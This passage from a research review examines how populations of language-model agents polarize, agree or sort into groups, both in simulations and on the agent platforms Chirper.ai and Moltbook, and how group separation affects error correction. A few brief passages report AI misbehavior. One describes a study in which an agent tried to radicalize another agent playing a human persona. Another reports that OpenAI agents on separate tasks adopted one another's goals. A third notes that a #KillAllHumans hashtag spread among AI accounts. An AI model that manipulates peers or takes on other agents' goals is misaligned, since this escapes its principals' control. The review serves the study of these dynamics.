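Chen offered agents a free change of team, but only after the ten rounds of play. Hardly any accepted, even when another team was richer. When the richest other team invited them, nearly all GPT-4o agents moved, but at most 3 percent of agents did on six of the stronger models. Agents on the poorest team usually said they stayed because their teammates had returned their support. Such loyalty could keep groups separate even when members are free to leave.

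The voting games of Del Giudice and colleagues come closest to combining the two processes, because agents picked new recipients in every round and the messages they received influenced their votes. But agents could not choose whose messages they received, or refuse any. Each agent also had to contact exactly two others every round, so it could not gradually stop sending messages. The communities the researchers found were based on matching votes, so a family could vote as a bloc while still receiving messages from all the others.

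## Simulated societies in which AI agents influence one another

Researchers have also let populations of language-model agents discuss a question for many rounds and recorded their final opinions. In one simulated society, the agents could change both their opinions and their partners, and they split into two camps. In most of the others, the researchers fixed who could hear whom, and the agents usually moved towards agreement.

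### A thousand agents that could change partners

*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 agents running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old. *Nature Communications* published the study in October 2026 under a new title. The figures below come from the preprint.

Each society discussed one issue: which American party to support, gun control, or a ban on abortion. Every agent held one of five opinions ranging from left to right. At the start, 40 percent were neutral and the rest leaned left or right, and no agent had a background or personality. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion and decided whether to keep talking to its current partner. If it declined, the software gave it a random new partner. The agent then wrote a message to persuade its partner, and all agents reconsidered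 their opinions after reading their contacts' messages. In Holme and Newman's model, a fixed probability determines whether an agent copies or rewires, whereas here the language model chose both whether to change partners and whether to change opinions.

The share of neutral agents fell from 40 percent to 22.5 percent on party support, 5.1 percent on abortion and 0.4 percent on gun control. The other agents formed a left-leaning camp and a right-leaning camp, and the left-leaning one was always larger.

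To find out why, the researchers paired agents that already shared an opinion. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after a single exchange, even though their partner agreed with them, while left-leaning agents did not switch to the right. The researchers then had agents check whether their messages, reasons and opinions matched the position they held, and rewrite whatever did not. The two camps were then about equal, so GPT-3.5's lean to the left cannot have divided the agents. But the check also discouraged agents from changing their minds, which may have made the camps firmer.

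Interactions within a camp grew by 156.8 to 382.7 percent, depending on the issue, reaching 48.5 to 88.3 percent of all interactions. Some of this growth would be expected from larger camps even if agents paired at random, an effect called baseline homophily. If 30 percent of agents lean left, 30 percent lean right and the rest are neutral, random pairing puts 18 percent of interactions within a camp, close to the starting share implied by the reported figures. If all the neutral agents then joined one of two equal camps, random pairing would raise that share to 50 percent.

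The rate of contact between the camps is better evidence of sorting. Only 7.4 to 10.2 percent of interactions were between agents from opposite camps, whereas random pairing would have given 18 percent at the start and 50 percent once there were two equal camps. So the agents avoided the other side, but the camps were not isolated, and a correction could still have passed between them. It is doubtful that a correction would have persuaded anyone, because hearing from opponents did not consistently make agents less extreme and sometimes made them more so.

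Piao and colleagues also replaced the network the agents had formed with a random or unchanging one, and one camp came to dominate. Since the model and the issues were the same, this is good evidence that the agents' choice of partners had sustained the second camp.

### Changing the network after the split

Piao and colleagues let a society polarize for 35 rounds and then tried five interventions. All five reduced polarization by a significant but small amount, though taking away the agents' choice of partners should dissolve the camps if that choice sustains them.

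Telling agents to be open-minded about other views worked best, with a reduction of 11.8 percent, followed by neutral messages from influential agents, with a reduction of 8.8 percent. Letting agents hear only from moderate opponents changed opinions by about 2 percent, and pairing agents at random also did less than the top two. Telling agents to seek out diverse partners had little effect because the network had almost stopped changing.

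Random contact therefore prevented two lasting camps when it was present from the start, but did little once the camps had formed. The results for neutral influencers show a similar difference. Neutral influencers lowered polarization by 28.2 percent when they were introduced without first letting the agents polarize, though that experiment used only 100 agents. An operator who plans to reassign AI agents' partners would probably do better to start early.

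Structural remedies also fell short in another simulation. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, reports that Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg filled a social media platform with GPT-4o chatbots and tried six changes, such as hiding follower counts and boosting diverse viewpoints. None worked satisfactorily. A chronological news feed spread attention more evenly but also brought extreme content to the top.

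### How far one agent moves another

The camps that formed in these societies could reflect either stubborn agents or agents that push one another away. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured this directly. An agent states an opinion between 0 and 100 and then learns a neighbour's opinion. Yang repeats the exchange with the neighbour's number changed and everything else the same, and fits a line:

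agent's new opinion = constant + γ × neighbour's stated opinion

The slope γ measures the agent's susceptibility. An agent with a γ of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a γ of 1 follows it completely. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a γ of 0.43, so raising its neighbour's number by 10 points raises its new opinion by 4.3. Because only the neighbour's statement changes, the measurement avoids confusing selection with influence, the problem Shalizi and Thomas described.

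The influence was hardly social, though. DeepSeek and Claude moved about as far when Yang gave them the number without a source as when he attributed it to a neighbour. In another test, none of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour's view, even when the agents had strong opinions.

Yang then placed agents in two communities, one that started with low opinions and one that started with high opinions. In all five models, the gap shrank to 38 to 55 percent of its original size. When Yang told agents to favour views that confirmed their own, the gap stayed at 102 to 109 percent. Yang concludes that agents on current models do not polarize on their own, and that the polarization researchers report comes from their instructions to the agents.

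However, agents can stay divided without pushing one another away. Yang also ran discussions in which six agents each read written arguments from all the others. Agents running on two of the models converged, but those running on the other three stayed far apart.

| Model | Pull of one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's written views | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59–76 |
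| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The pairwise measurement ranked the models in almost the reverse order of their tendency to reach agreement. The two models that moved least in response to a single neighbour reached agreement, while the one that moved most did not. This is partly because a written argument is a different kind of evidence from a number. A single neighbour's argument moved GPT-5.5 about twice as much as a number did (0.35 against 0.18), but moved DeepSeek less (0.27 against 0.43).

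The rest of the explanation is how agents combine several opinions. In DeGroot's averaging and in models of bounded confidence, an agent that moves for one neighbour must move at least as far for five neighbours who hold the same view. Claude and GPT did move about three times as far for numbers from five neighbours as for a number from one. But DeepSeek moved for one written argument and hardly at all for a group's. Yang suggests that agents react to whether their neighbours agree, rather than simply adding up each one's influence. The evidence is only suggestive, since the negative link between the two measurements across 15 models could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

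The group measurement predicted the final spread much better. Across 16 models, the spread tended to be smaller when a group's written views exerted a stronger pull (a correlation of −0.70). Tests of whether a group of agents will accept an outsider's correction should therefore use a group, because an agent that gives way one-to-one may not do so among its peers.

### Friendly and unfriendly neighbours

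El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied over 10,000 simulated communities, most of them with 32 agents. The agents either chose between two answers to a mathematics problem or decided whether to accept or reject a political statement. For mathematics, each agent had seen the solution to a different problem. For politics, each had a profile based on a real person, including political alignment. The researchers set which agents were connected, kept those connections unchanged, and marked each as friendly or unfriendly. Over eight rounds, agents read their neighbours' messages in separate inboxes for friendly and unfriendly connections, and answered again.

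El and colleagues score each agent's opinion from −1 to 1 and distinguish three regimes using two averages:

net opinion = average of the agents' opinions

conviction = average of the squared opinions

If five of ten agents have an opinion of −1 and the other five have an opinion of 1, their net opinion is 0 and their conviction is 1, which is polarization. If the opinions are −0.2 and 0.2 instead, the net opinion is still 0 but conviction is only 0.04, which is indifference. In a consensus, both conviction and the size of the net opinion are high.

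Most communities started indifferent and became more committed as they talked, and the share of communities in consensus rose steadily. The researchers chose the boundaries between the regimes to put the same number of observations in each, so these results do not show how common polarization was in absolute terms.

They then fitted an equation to the agents' changes of opinion:

chance of answering "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−h)

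h = a × (friendly neighbours for "yes" − friendly neighbours for "no") + b × (unfriendly neighbours for "yes" − unfriendly neighbours for "no") + the agent's own leaning

A positive weight means that neighbours attract the agent to their answer, and a negative one that they repel it. The friendly weight *a* ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across the four small models tested. The unfriendly weight *b* was usually positive too, so even unfriendly neighbours tended to attract the agent. Only GPT-4o mini on political statements showed noticeable repulsion (*b* = −0.47, compared with *a* = 3.00). El and colleagues argue that two camps stay apart only if repulsion is about as strong as attraction, or if the agents' own leanings are strong and opposed.

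On mathematics problems, communities switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse, and neighbours with the right answer had more influence than neighbours with the wrong one. But whether a neighbour was friendly mattered more than whether it was right. The fitted weights for GPT-4o mini add up to 2.91 for a friendly neighbour with the wrong answer and 0.23 for an unfriendly neighbour with the right one. For the other three models, the friendly but mistaken neighbour had about 1.5 to 5 times as much weight as the unfriendly but correct one. A correction from an outsider therefore made an agent more likely to choose the right answer, but an agent with several mistaken friends would probably still have agreed with them.

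### Agreeing on arbitrary choices

Agents agree most reliably when the choice is arbitrary. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 agents played a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five games, and their prompts did not mention a wider population. Every population still settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

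Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in their first choice. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined this bias with pairs of words. They recorded how likely a model was to pick each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly.

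Populations nearly always agreed on a word, and the larger they were, the more predictable the winning word became. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations settled on the same word in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. For another pair, populations of six or more Llama agents settled on the word that a single Llama agent tended not to choose. For two pairs of words, large Llama populations never agreed.

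These percentages also indicate that two isolated groups running on the same model would pick different words about 40 percent of the time with ten agents in each group, and about 4 percent of the time with 100 in each. If a bias towards a wrong answer worked the same way, two large groups could make the same mistake without any contact, and comparing their answers would not expose it.

Agents can also agree without a reward for doing so. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options, then repeatedly showed a random agent everyone else's choice and asked it to choose again. For nearly every model, one formula described the result:

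chance of choosing option A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here *m* is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, and the researchers call β the majority force. Suppose 30 of 50 agents choose A, so *m* is 0.2. With a β of 1, an agent chooses A 60 percent of the time, about as often as if it had copied one of the 50 at random. With a β of 3, it chooses A 77 percent of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

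The majority force weakens as groups get larger, so each model has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), an August report on the version in *Science Advances*, puts this limit at around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest tested.

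In a simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, 150 Llama agents ended up in small groups that each agreed internally. Whenever a group had failed to agree after a set time, the software divided its members by opinion and stopped showing each part the other's choices. The agents disagreed because they followed the majority too weakly in a large group. This limit on agreement does not come from homophily, since the agents had not avoided one another.

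### Why some societies split and others agreed

The studies differ in several ways at once, so the most informative comparisons are those in which one team changed one thing. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, Ohagi (2024) varied whose opinions the agents read. In each of ten rounds, 100 agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 each read the opinions of five others on questions such as whether AI should have human rights. The software was more likely to match an agent with others who were on its side and more extreme. A moderate agent was about 15 times as likely to be matched with an extreme ally as with an extreme opponent under the strong setting, and about three times as likely under the weak setting.

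Agents tended to settle on one shared opinion under the weak setting and more often split between the two extremes under the strong one. But GPT-4 agents discussing in English whether graduates should pursue a doctorate or take a job polarized under both settings, and GPT-3.5 agents discussing in Japanese agreed under both.

| Study | Who decided the contacts | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
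| Piao and colleagues | Agents | Politics | Two camps |
| Piao and colleagues | Researchers, random or fixed network | Politics | One camp dominated |
| Ohagi | Software, strongly favouring extreme allies | AI rights, careers | Often both extremes |
| Ohagi | Software, weakly favouring them | AI rights, careers | Often one opinion |
| Yang | Researchers, two communities | Ratings from 0 to 100 | Gap about halved |
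| El and colleagues | Researchers, friendly and unfriendly ties | Mathematics, politics | Growing consensus |
| Ashery and colleagues | Software, random pairs | Arbitrary letters | Agreement |

Who decides which agents hear from each other explains more of the differences in the table than any other factor. The two teams that varied this while keeping the agents and questions the same both found more division when agents mainly heard from their own side. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for Ohagi's GPT-4 agents or for the three models whose six-agent discussions stayed divided even though every agent heard all the others.

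Assigned political personas explain less about whether agents split than one might expect. The agents in *Physics of Agents* had detailed political profiles and still moved towards consensus, while the agents of Piao and colleagues had only an opinion and split. Instructions about how to treat other views have a stronger effect. Such an instruction kept Yang's communities apart, and Piao and colleagues found that polarization rose with the share of agents they had told to favour views that confirmed their own.

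Personas may matter more when another agent exploits them. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Menczer, 2026) describes conversations in which one agent tried to radicalize another that was playing a human persona. The first agent was more successful when it reinforced a belief the persona already held than when it promoted one the persona had considered unimportant. Something similar could happen inside a camp, although ordinary members have no instruction to radicalize anyone.

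GPT-3.5's age could well explain the polarization. In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that did not fit the formula, and its agents even leaned slightly against small majorities. A minority camp would survive more easily if agents only weakly followed the majority. However, Piao and colleagues report comparable polarization with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and ChatGLM, and GPT-4 polarized more than GPT-3.5 in Ohagi's experiments. Yang tested newer models but kept the networks fixed, so those results do not show how the models would behave if they could drop partners.

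Whether agents split also depends on the kind of question. They can agree on a meaningless letter because they have no reason to defend one, and on a mathematics problem because they can check a neighbour's argument. Neither applies to political questions, and training text is full of people taking sides on them. But Piao and colleagues say their findings also held for the theory that the Earth is flat, so agents can split even over a question that has a right answer.

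The most likely explanation is that some questions and models allow agents to divide, and choosing partners then keeps them divided. A direct test would run the same current model on political and factual questions, with and without the freedom to drop partners. *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (Gu, Luo and colleagues) presents a framework in which language models both update opinions and rewire the network. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) describes another that separately varies the network, the agents' social roles and their specialist training.

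### Whether the agents are really influencing one another

Agents in a simulation may reach an outcome because they know what the researcher is looking for. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), Zhou and colleagues proposed standards for such studies and found that models often guess a simulation's purpose from its instructions. An agent that recognises a study of polarization could behave like a stubborn partisan because that is the expected role. Barrie and Törnberg make the related criticism that researchers cannot distinguish behaviour that appears emergent from data leakage, where models repeat outcomes described in their training text.

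The naming game is open to the second criticism, since researchers had published on it for years before they tried it with language models. A model trained on this work might have learned that players usually end up agreeing. It is less likely to have learned which word should win at which population size, or that a large group should reverse a single agent's preference. The results of Flint and colleagues are therefore harder to explain by leakage than agreement itself is.

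Both criticisms weaken claims about people more than claims about AI agents. If GPT-3.5 splits into camps because its training text describes American partisans, the simulation is weak evidence about why Americans divide. But agents deployed with similar prompts might split for the same reason, and the split would be just as real an obstacle to correcting errors. The criticism does undermine any assumption that agents with ordinary work instructions would behave like agents asked which party they support.

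Agents may also converge without influencing one another, because they share the same training. The clearest sign is that opinions shift even among agents that already agree. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises an experiment by Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello in which like-minded agents discussed a polarizing topic. The agents' opinions drifted, often towards liberal positions, and tests of single agents did not detect this bias. In *Physics of Agents*, by contrast, three of the four models drifted to the right on political statements.

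Yang devised a test for agreement that training imposes. It starts groups at different average opinions and compares where they begin with where they end:

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × the model's own prior opinion

A κ of 0 means the group averaged its members' opinions, and a κ of 1 means it ended at the opinion the model gives when asked alone, wherever the group began. On debatable claims, such as those about remote work or nuclear power, groups on all four models did little more than average their members' opinions. On settled facts, however, Yang found that the result depended on the model. Claude groups discussing the claim that the Earth is flat started at an average agreement of about 48 out of 100 and ended about 46 points lower, close to the model's own answer of 2. GPT-5.5 groups did the same, while DeepSeek groups fell by about 18 points and Gemini groups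 barely moved.

Yang also asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, because an answer of 2 is near the bottom of the scale, where opinions might have collected anyway. Qwen groups ended at the correct figure of 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly did the same, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting average.

Yang treats such agreement as an artefact because the agents' exchange of views did not produce it. It can still help with error-checking, since an isolated Qwen group that starts with a wrong figure for the Earth's water can correct itself. But if the model's own answer is wrong, every group running on it drifts to the same error, and contact among those groups cannot reveal it. Gemini groups in these tests, by contrast, kept roughly the average they were given, so a group that started out mostly wrong would have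 needed correction from outside.

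## What has been observed on social networks of AI agents

On public platforms, AI agents can interact for months, choosing whom to follow and answer, without a researcher setting the question. Researchers have studied two such platforms in detail: Chirper.ai, which resembles X, and Moltbook, which resembles Reddit. Accounts on both platforms formed communities, but nearly all of these communities stayed connected to the rest of the network.

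### Who follows whom on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai opened in April 2023. A person writes a short description of an account's identity and interests, and a language model then runs the account, posting, replying, searching for posts and deciding whom to follow. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), the platform grew to over 45,000 accounts within months.

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 AI agent accounts over about a year. They converted each account's posts into a list of numbers representing their content, and scored how similar the lists were. They also divided the network of who follows whom into communities. On average, an account was 1.22 times as similar to members of its own community as to random accounts outside it.

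This figure could reflect either selection or influence. Knowing when one agent started following another helps to tell them apart, because influence through a tie cannot begin before the tie exists.

Hashemi and Macy report that accounts were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts at the time of connection. However, the figure is an account's average similarity to the accounts it followed divided by its average similarity to those it did not, so it is not a ratio of probabilities. Their formula also averages all of an account's posts, with no cut-off at the date of the follow, so later posts could have raised the figure. Measuring similarity at the time of the follow was meant to avoid this problem.

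Connected accounts also became about six times as similar over a year, including accounts that started without a description. This is consistent with connected accounts influencing each other, but the accounts' writing may have been converging across the whole platform. Posts became easier for an AI-text detector to recognise as machine-written as the year went on. Comparing connected accounts with pairs that never connected would help separate the two explanations.

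### Choosing first and adapting later

In a year-long study of gender on Chirper.ai, Fadaei and colleagues collected data on over 70,000 accounts and analysed the 20,080 that wrote mainly in English and had posted at least 100 times. They used GPT-4o mini to score every active account's language each week, from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). Individual accounts often moved back and forth on this scale.

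In all 52 weeks, accounts followed others with similar scores more often than expected by chance. Selection, the preference for similar accounts when forming new ties, was less steady. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two unconnected accounts' scores lowered the odds of a new tie by 17.5 percent. The effect then disappeared, became a weak preference for accounts with different scores in weeks 17 to 32, and later returned.

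The researchers found clear evidence of influence only in weeks 33 to 48. In the second half of that period, when the accounts that an account followed had an average score one standard deviation higher, they shifted its score the next week by an estimated 0.25 standard deviations.

Fadaei and colleagues conclude that accounts first chose similar neighbours and later adapted to them. The early preference for similar accounts disappeared in weeks 9 to 16, but this could be partly because the platform replaced OpenAI's models with open-source ones during those weeks, around July 2023.

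The influence estimate also depends on the assumption that accounts two steps away affect an account only through its direct contacts. The researchers used the scores of these more distant accounts to predict the direct contacts' scores, because it is hard to separate the effects that two accounts have on each other at the same time. On Chirper.ai, accounts can also search for posts and read trending ones, so the more distant accounts probably have other routes of influence.

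### Political camps of unequal size

An earlier study compared Chirper.ai with Mastodon, a social network used by people, on posting style, accounts' positions in the network and abusive posts. Hashemi and Macy compared political sorting on Chirper.ai with published figures for human networks, and the measures seem to contradict one another.

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
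| Assortativity coefficient r | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Ties within a camp, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Ties between camps, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| One-sidedness of ties | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |

The top two rows suggest that Chirper.ai was less divided than human networks, and the bottom two suggest that it was more divided. Much of this disagreement arises because the two political groups differ in size. Of the 1,988 accounts with a clear leaning, 1,678 were liberal and 310 were conservative. An account that chose its connections from these at random would have about 84 percent liberal connections, so they would look one-sided even if the account ignored politics.

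The figures also imply that conservative accounts had only about a third as many ties as expected from their share of accounts, which partly explains why they had so few ties to liberals. The coefficient r adjusts for this. Its value of 0.13 means that ties between the camps were 13 percent rarer than expected from the number of ties each camp had. This sorting is weak, far from the near-complete political separation that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found when agents chose partners from a list.

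Accounts that had posted toxic messages also sorted weakly, with an r of 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks.

### Communities and conversations on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post and people watch. Meta later bought it. Many of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent on Moltbook fetches a checklist from the site every 30 minutes, then looks at the feed and may comment or post.

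Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found 14 communities among about 6,000 agents that had replied to one another in Moltbook's first three and a half days. Community-finding methods can divide even a random network, so such a count needs to be compared with a random baseline. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, made a baseline by shuffling the ties while keeping each agent's number of ties unchanged. The real network had substantially higher modularity than the shuffled ones, so differences in how many ties agents have do not fully explain its communities.

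Shared interests do not explain the groups on Moltbook well. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts from Moltbook's first 40 days and found that 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a sub-forum that matched their own profile. In 92.5 percent of sub-forums, every topic appeared in roughly equal proportions. Moltbook therefore offers less evidence than Chirper.ai that similar agents group together, at least in where they post.

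Moltbook differs most from human networks in how rarely agents answer one another. Holtz puts reciprocity, the share of ties that run in both directions, at 19.7 percent, compared with 30 to 70 percent in some human networks. Price and colleagues found about 1 percent over 12 days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 percent over 40 days. All three figures are low, and they differ partly because Holtz included replies to comments, while Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, also found prominent hubs and little sustained exchange between pairs of agents.

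On Chirper.ai, 42.8 percent of follow ties were mutual, about the same share as in human networks. This does not show that its agents talked to each other more, because two accounts can follow each other without ever talking.

Conversations on Moltbook were also shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6 percent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Only 0.5 percent of threads reached a third level, whereas human Reddit threads commonly reach ten or more levels once a conversation develops. Half of first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post.

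### Whether any groups were isolated

High modularity does not establish that communities are isolated, because a community with many internal ties can also be well connected to others. In the network Holtz studied, over 97 percent of agents belonged to one connected part, and any two of them were about three steps apart on average. Hou and Ji also found replies between the large communities.

Price and colleagues came closest to finding a sizeable isolated group. Among the 40 largest sub-forums, they identified two, m/fomolt and m/crab-rave, whose agents rarely posted outside the pair. The pair is a poor example of a group protecting its beliefs, because over 100 of the posts in m/crab-rave consisted entirely of lobster emojis. The researchers also found 99 tight communities among 804 agents, with a modularity of 0.90, but only after removing every sub-forum with more than 100 members, which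 is where agents from different communities met.

In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a main network and four small groups with no ties to it. They had only 3,050 posts because the site limited how much they could download. A missing comment can make two connected groups look separate, so a small sample tends to overstate isolation.

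The same network looks much more fragmented when comments are treated as one-way links. Ting and colleagues found 366 groups in which every agent could reach every other by following comments in the direction they were made. Their other figures imply a total of only about 380 agents, so nearly every agent was in a group by itself. When one agent commented on another's post, there was seldom a chain of comments leading back to the first agent.

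The follow network on Chirper.ai was tightly connected too, with an average of three steps between accounts. But Fadaei and colleagues' data did not record unfollowing, so each weekly network contained every tie formed up to that point. The data therefore could not have revealed a split like the one in Holme and Newman's model, which depends on agents dropping ties.

Agents can also form a single group when they are meant to work separately. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on separate tasks shared findings and adopted one another's goals.

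### People, platforms and short lives

Piao and colleagues knew what every agent in their simulated society had been told. Researchers studying a live platform lack much of that information, and several other processes can produce the same patterns as homophily and imitation.

Accounts may be similar because the same person created them. Someone who creates ten accounts about cats has made ten similar accounts before any of them follows another. Fadaei and colleagues recorded each account's creator, so researchers could test whether accounts with different creators sort as strongly. On Moltbook, it is also uncertain which accounts were agents. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report on a security hole that also indicated weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent was operating an account. Hou and Ji recommend treating the site as a hybrid of people and AI.

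A single source can also run many accounts. Price and colleagues mapped the 100 best-connected agents by where they posted and found that the tightest cluster was 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano, several with nearly identical names. Holtz found that 34.1 percent of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates accounted for 16.1 percent of all messages. Such accounts look like a close community of agents that copy one another, possibly only because they received the same instructions. If so, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one account's opinion.

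Platforms also influence which accounts agents follow. Chirper.ai offers an account a small set of possible actions, typically drawn from recent activity, and the account chooses among them. If the accounts it can follow already resemble it, it will follow similar accounts even if it has no preference for them. A fair baseline would be the accounts that the platform offered, but both Chirper.ai studies compared followed accounts with a much wider pool.

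On Moltbook, the site's instructions had an even more visible effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the site's pages to identify six changes to the instructions, and matched them to changes in behaviour. Comments reached 2.2 million on one day in early February. A week later they fell below 10,000 a day while agents published up to 148,897 posts, and a new checklist in March halved the number of daily posts. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. Low reciprocity on Moltbook may therefore reflect the checklist's contents more than how AI agents generally behave. These findings also suggest that an operator could change how often agents check one another's claims by adding a step to the checklist.

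The Moltbook studies are also short, covering between three and a half and 40 days, and most agents were active for much less time. Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last recorded action. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 percent of the agents that acted at least five times had stopped before the last two days of their study. On Chirper.ai, clear evidence of influence appeared only after 32 weeks. If groups on Moltbook separated that slowly, none of these studies could have detected it.

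Neither Chirper.ai study sorted ties by model variant, so it is also unknown whether accounts running on the same model family were more likely to connect.

### Contact without correction

More than two-thirds of the ties in Price and colleagues' network of Moltbook comments crossed community boundaries, but agents rarely used this contact to disagree. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes among 6.7 million comments. They also used a language model trained on human arguments to classify how comments related to the posts they answered. The model classified 64.6 percent of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post and 0.01 percent as conflicting with it. It may have missed some disagreement, but if agents were routinely correcting one another, it missed nearly all of it.

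Post authors also had to notice a correction, and 91.4 percent of them never commented in their own threads, though some may have read the replies without answering. These results suggest that undetected errors and ignored corrections were larger obstacles on Moltbook than a lack of contact between agents. The rate of failed corrections can't be calculated from these results, because the researchers did not establish how many posts contained errors.

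Hashemi and Macy traced how two slogans spread on Chirper.ai. The hashtag #AIRights started with a well-connected account and reached 1,833 accounts, while #KillAllHumans started at the edge of the network and reached 91. Because they traced only one slogan from each starting position, the difference could be due to the slogans themselves rather than where they started. Neither slogan is a factual claim that another account could have disproved.

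Studies of live platforms mostly count ties between agents and compare their texts. They rarely check whether anyone outside a group corrects its false claims. That would require identifying false claims, tracing each one to a group, and checking whether an outsider contradicted it and whether the group then changed its answer.

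## How separation affects error-checking in theory

The chance that an outsider sees a mistaken claim, notices the error and is believed is the product of three probabilities:

chance of correction = contact × detection × uptake

Each value is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of a correction is the product of these values, so a single value near zero makes a correction very unlikely, however high the others are. The effect of losing contact with other groups depends on whether outsiders notice more errors than insiders do, and on how readily the group believes outsiders.

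### A review from inside or outside

Suppose a group has made a mistake and one agent reviews the group's work. The numbers here are invented. A member of the group notices the mistake with probability 0.4, since it tends to make the same mistakes as the others, and the group believes its own member with probability 0.9. An outsider notices the mistake with probability 0.7, but the group believes an outsider with probability 0.5.

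insider: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

outsider: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The outsider is much better at finding the error, but it is the better reviewer only if the group believes it more than about 51 percent of the time. The table shows the chance that one review corrects the error, depending on how often the reviewer is an outsider and how often the group believes outsiders.

| Share of reviews by outsiders | Group believes outsiders 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
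|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 20% | 32% | 36% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| All | 14% | 35% | 63% |

In the ten-agent network with 16 ties inside families and four across, 20 percent of reviews would come from outsiders if reviews arrived along random ties. After the rewiring, none would. Losing these reviews lowers the chance of correction by five percentage points if the group trusts outsiders as much as its own members, and has no effect if it believes them half of the time. With very low trust, the group does better without outside reviews, but only because each one replaces an inside review. Outside reviews added to the inside ones could not lower the chance of correction.

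A discount of this kind is realistic for AI agents, since the models Soffer and colleagues tested followed an out-group majority less than half as often as an in-group one. People also discount outsiders, even on subjects unrelated to what divides them. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that people turned to others who shared their politics for help with unrelated tasks, even when someone else was more accurate, and were also more influenced by them.

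Trusting outside reviewers more can leave a group worse off, because reviewers also object to claims that are right. Suppose 20 of a group's 100 claims are wrong, and outsiders object to 70 percent of the wrong claims and 20 percent of the right ones. They would raise 14 valid objections and 16 mistaken ones. If abandoning a right claim is as bad as keeping a wrong one, the group would do worse by accepting every objection than by ignoring them all. It would benefit from the objections only if it could tell valid ones from mistaken ones, for example by checking the evidence.

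### When several reviewers count as one

An outsider's main advantage is that it may notice errors that every insider misses, but comparing single reviews hides this. Suppose an insider has reviewed the claim and the group can add a second reviewer. The group decides separately whether to believe each reviewer.

| Second reviewer | Chance that at least one review corrects the error |
|---|---|
| Insider that notices errors independently of the first | 59.0% |
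| Outsider that notices errors independently of the first | 58.4% |
| Insider that notices exactly the same errors as the first | 39.6% |

The second insider is slightly better than the outsider if it detects errors independently of the first, but almost useless if it has the same blind spots. With these numbers, a correlation of only about 0.03 between what the two insiders notice is enough to make the outsider the better choice.

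The same problem arises when agents average their estimates. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. (The variance is the average squared error if the estimates are right on average.) If the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is instead (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single estimate. The average is then only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates:

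effective number of estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

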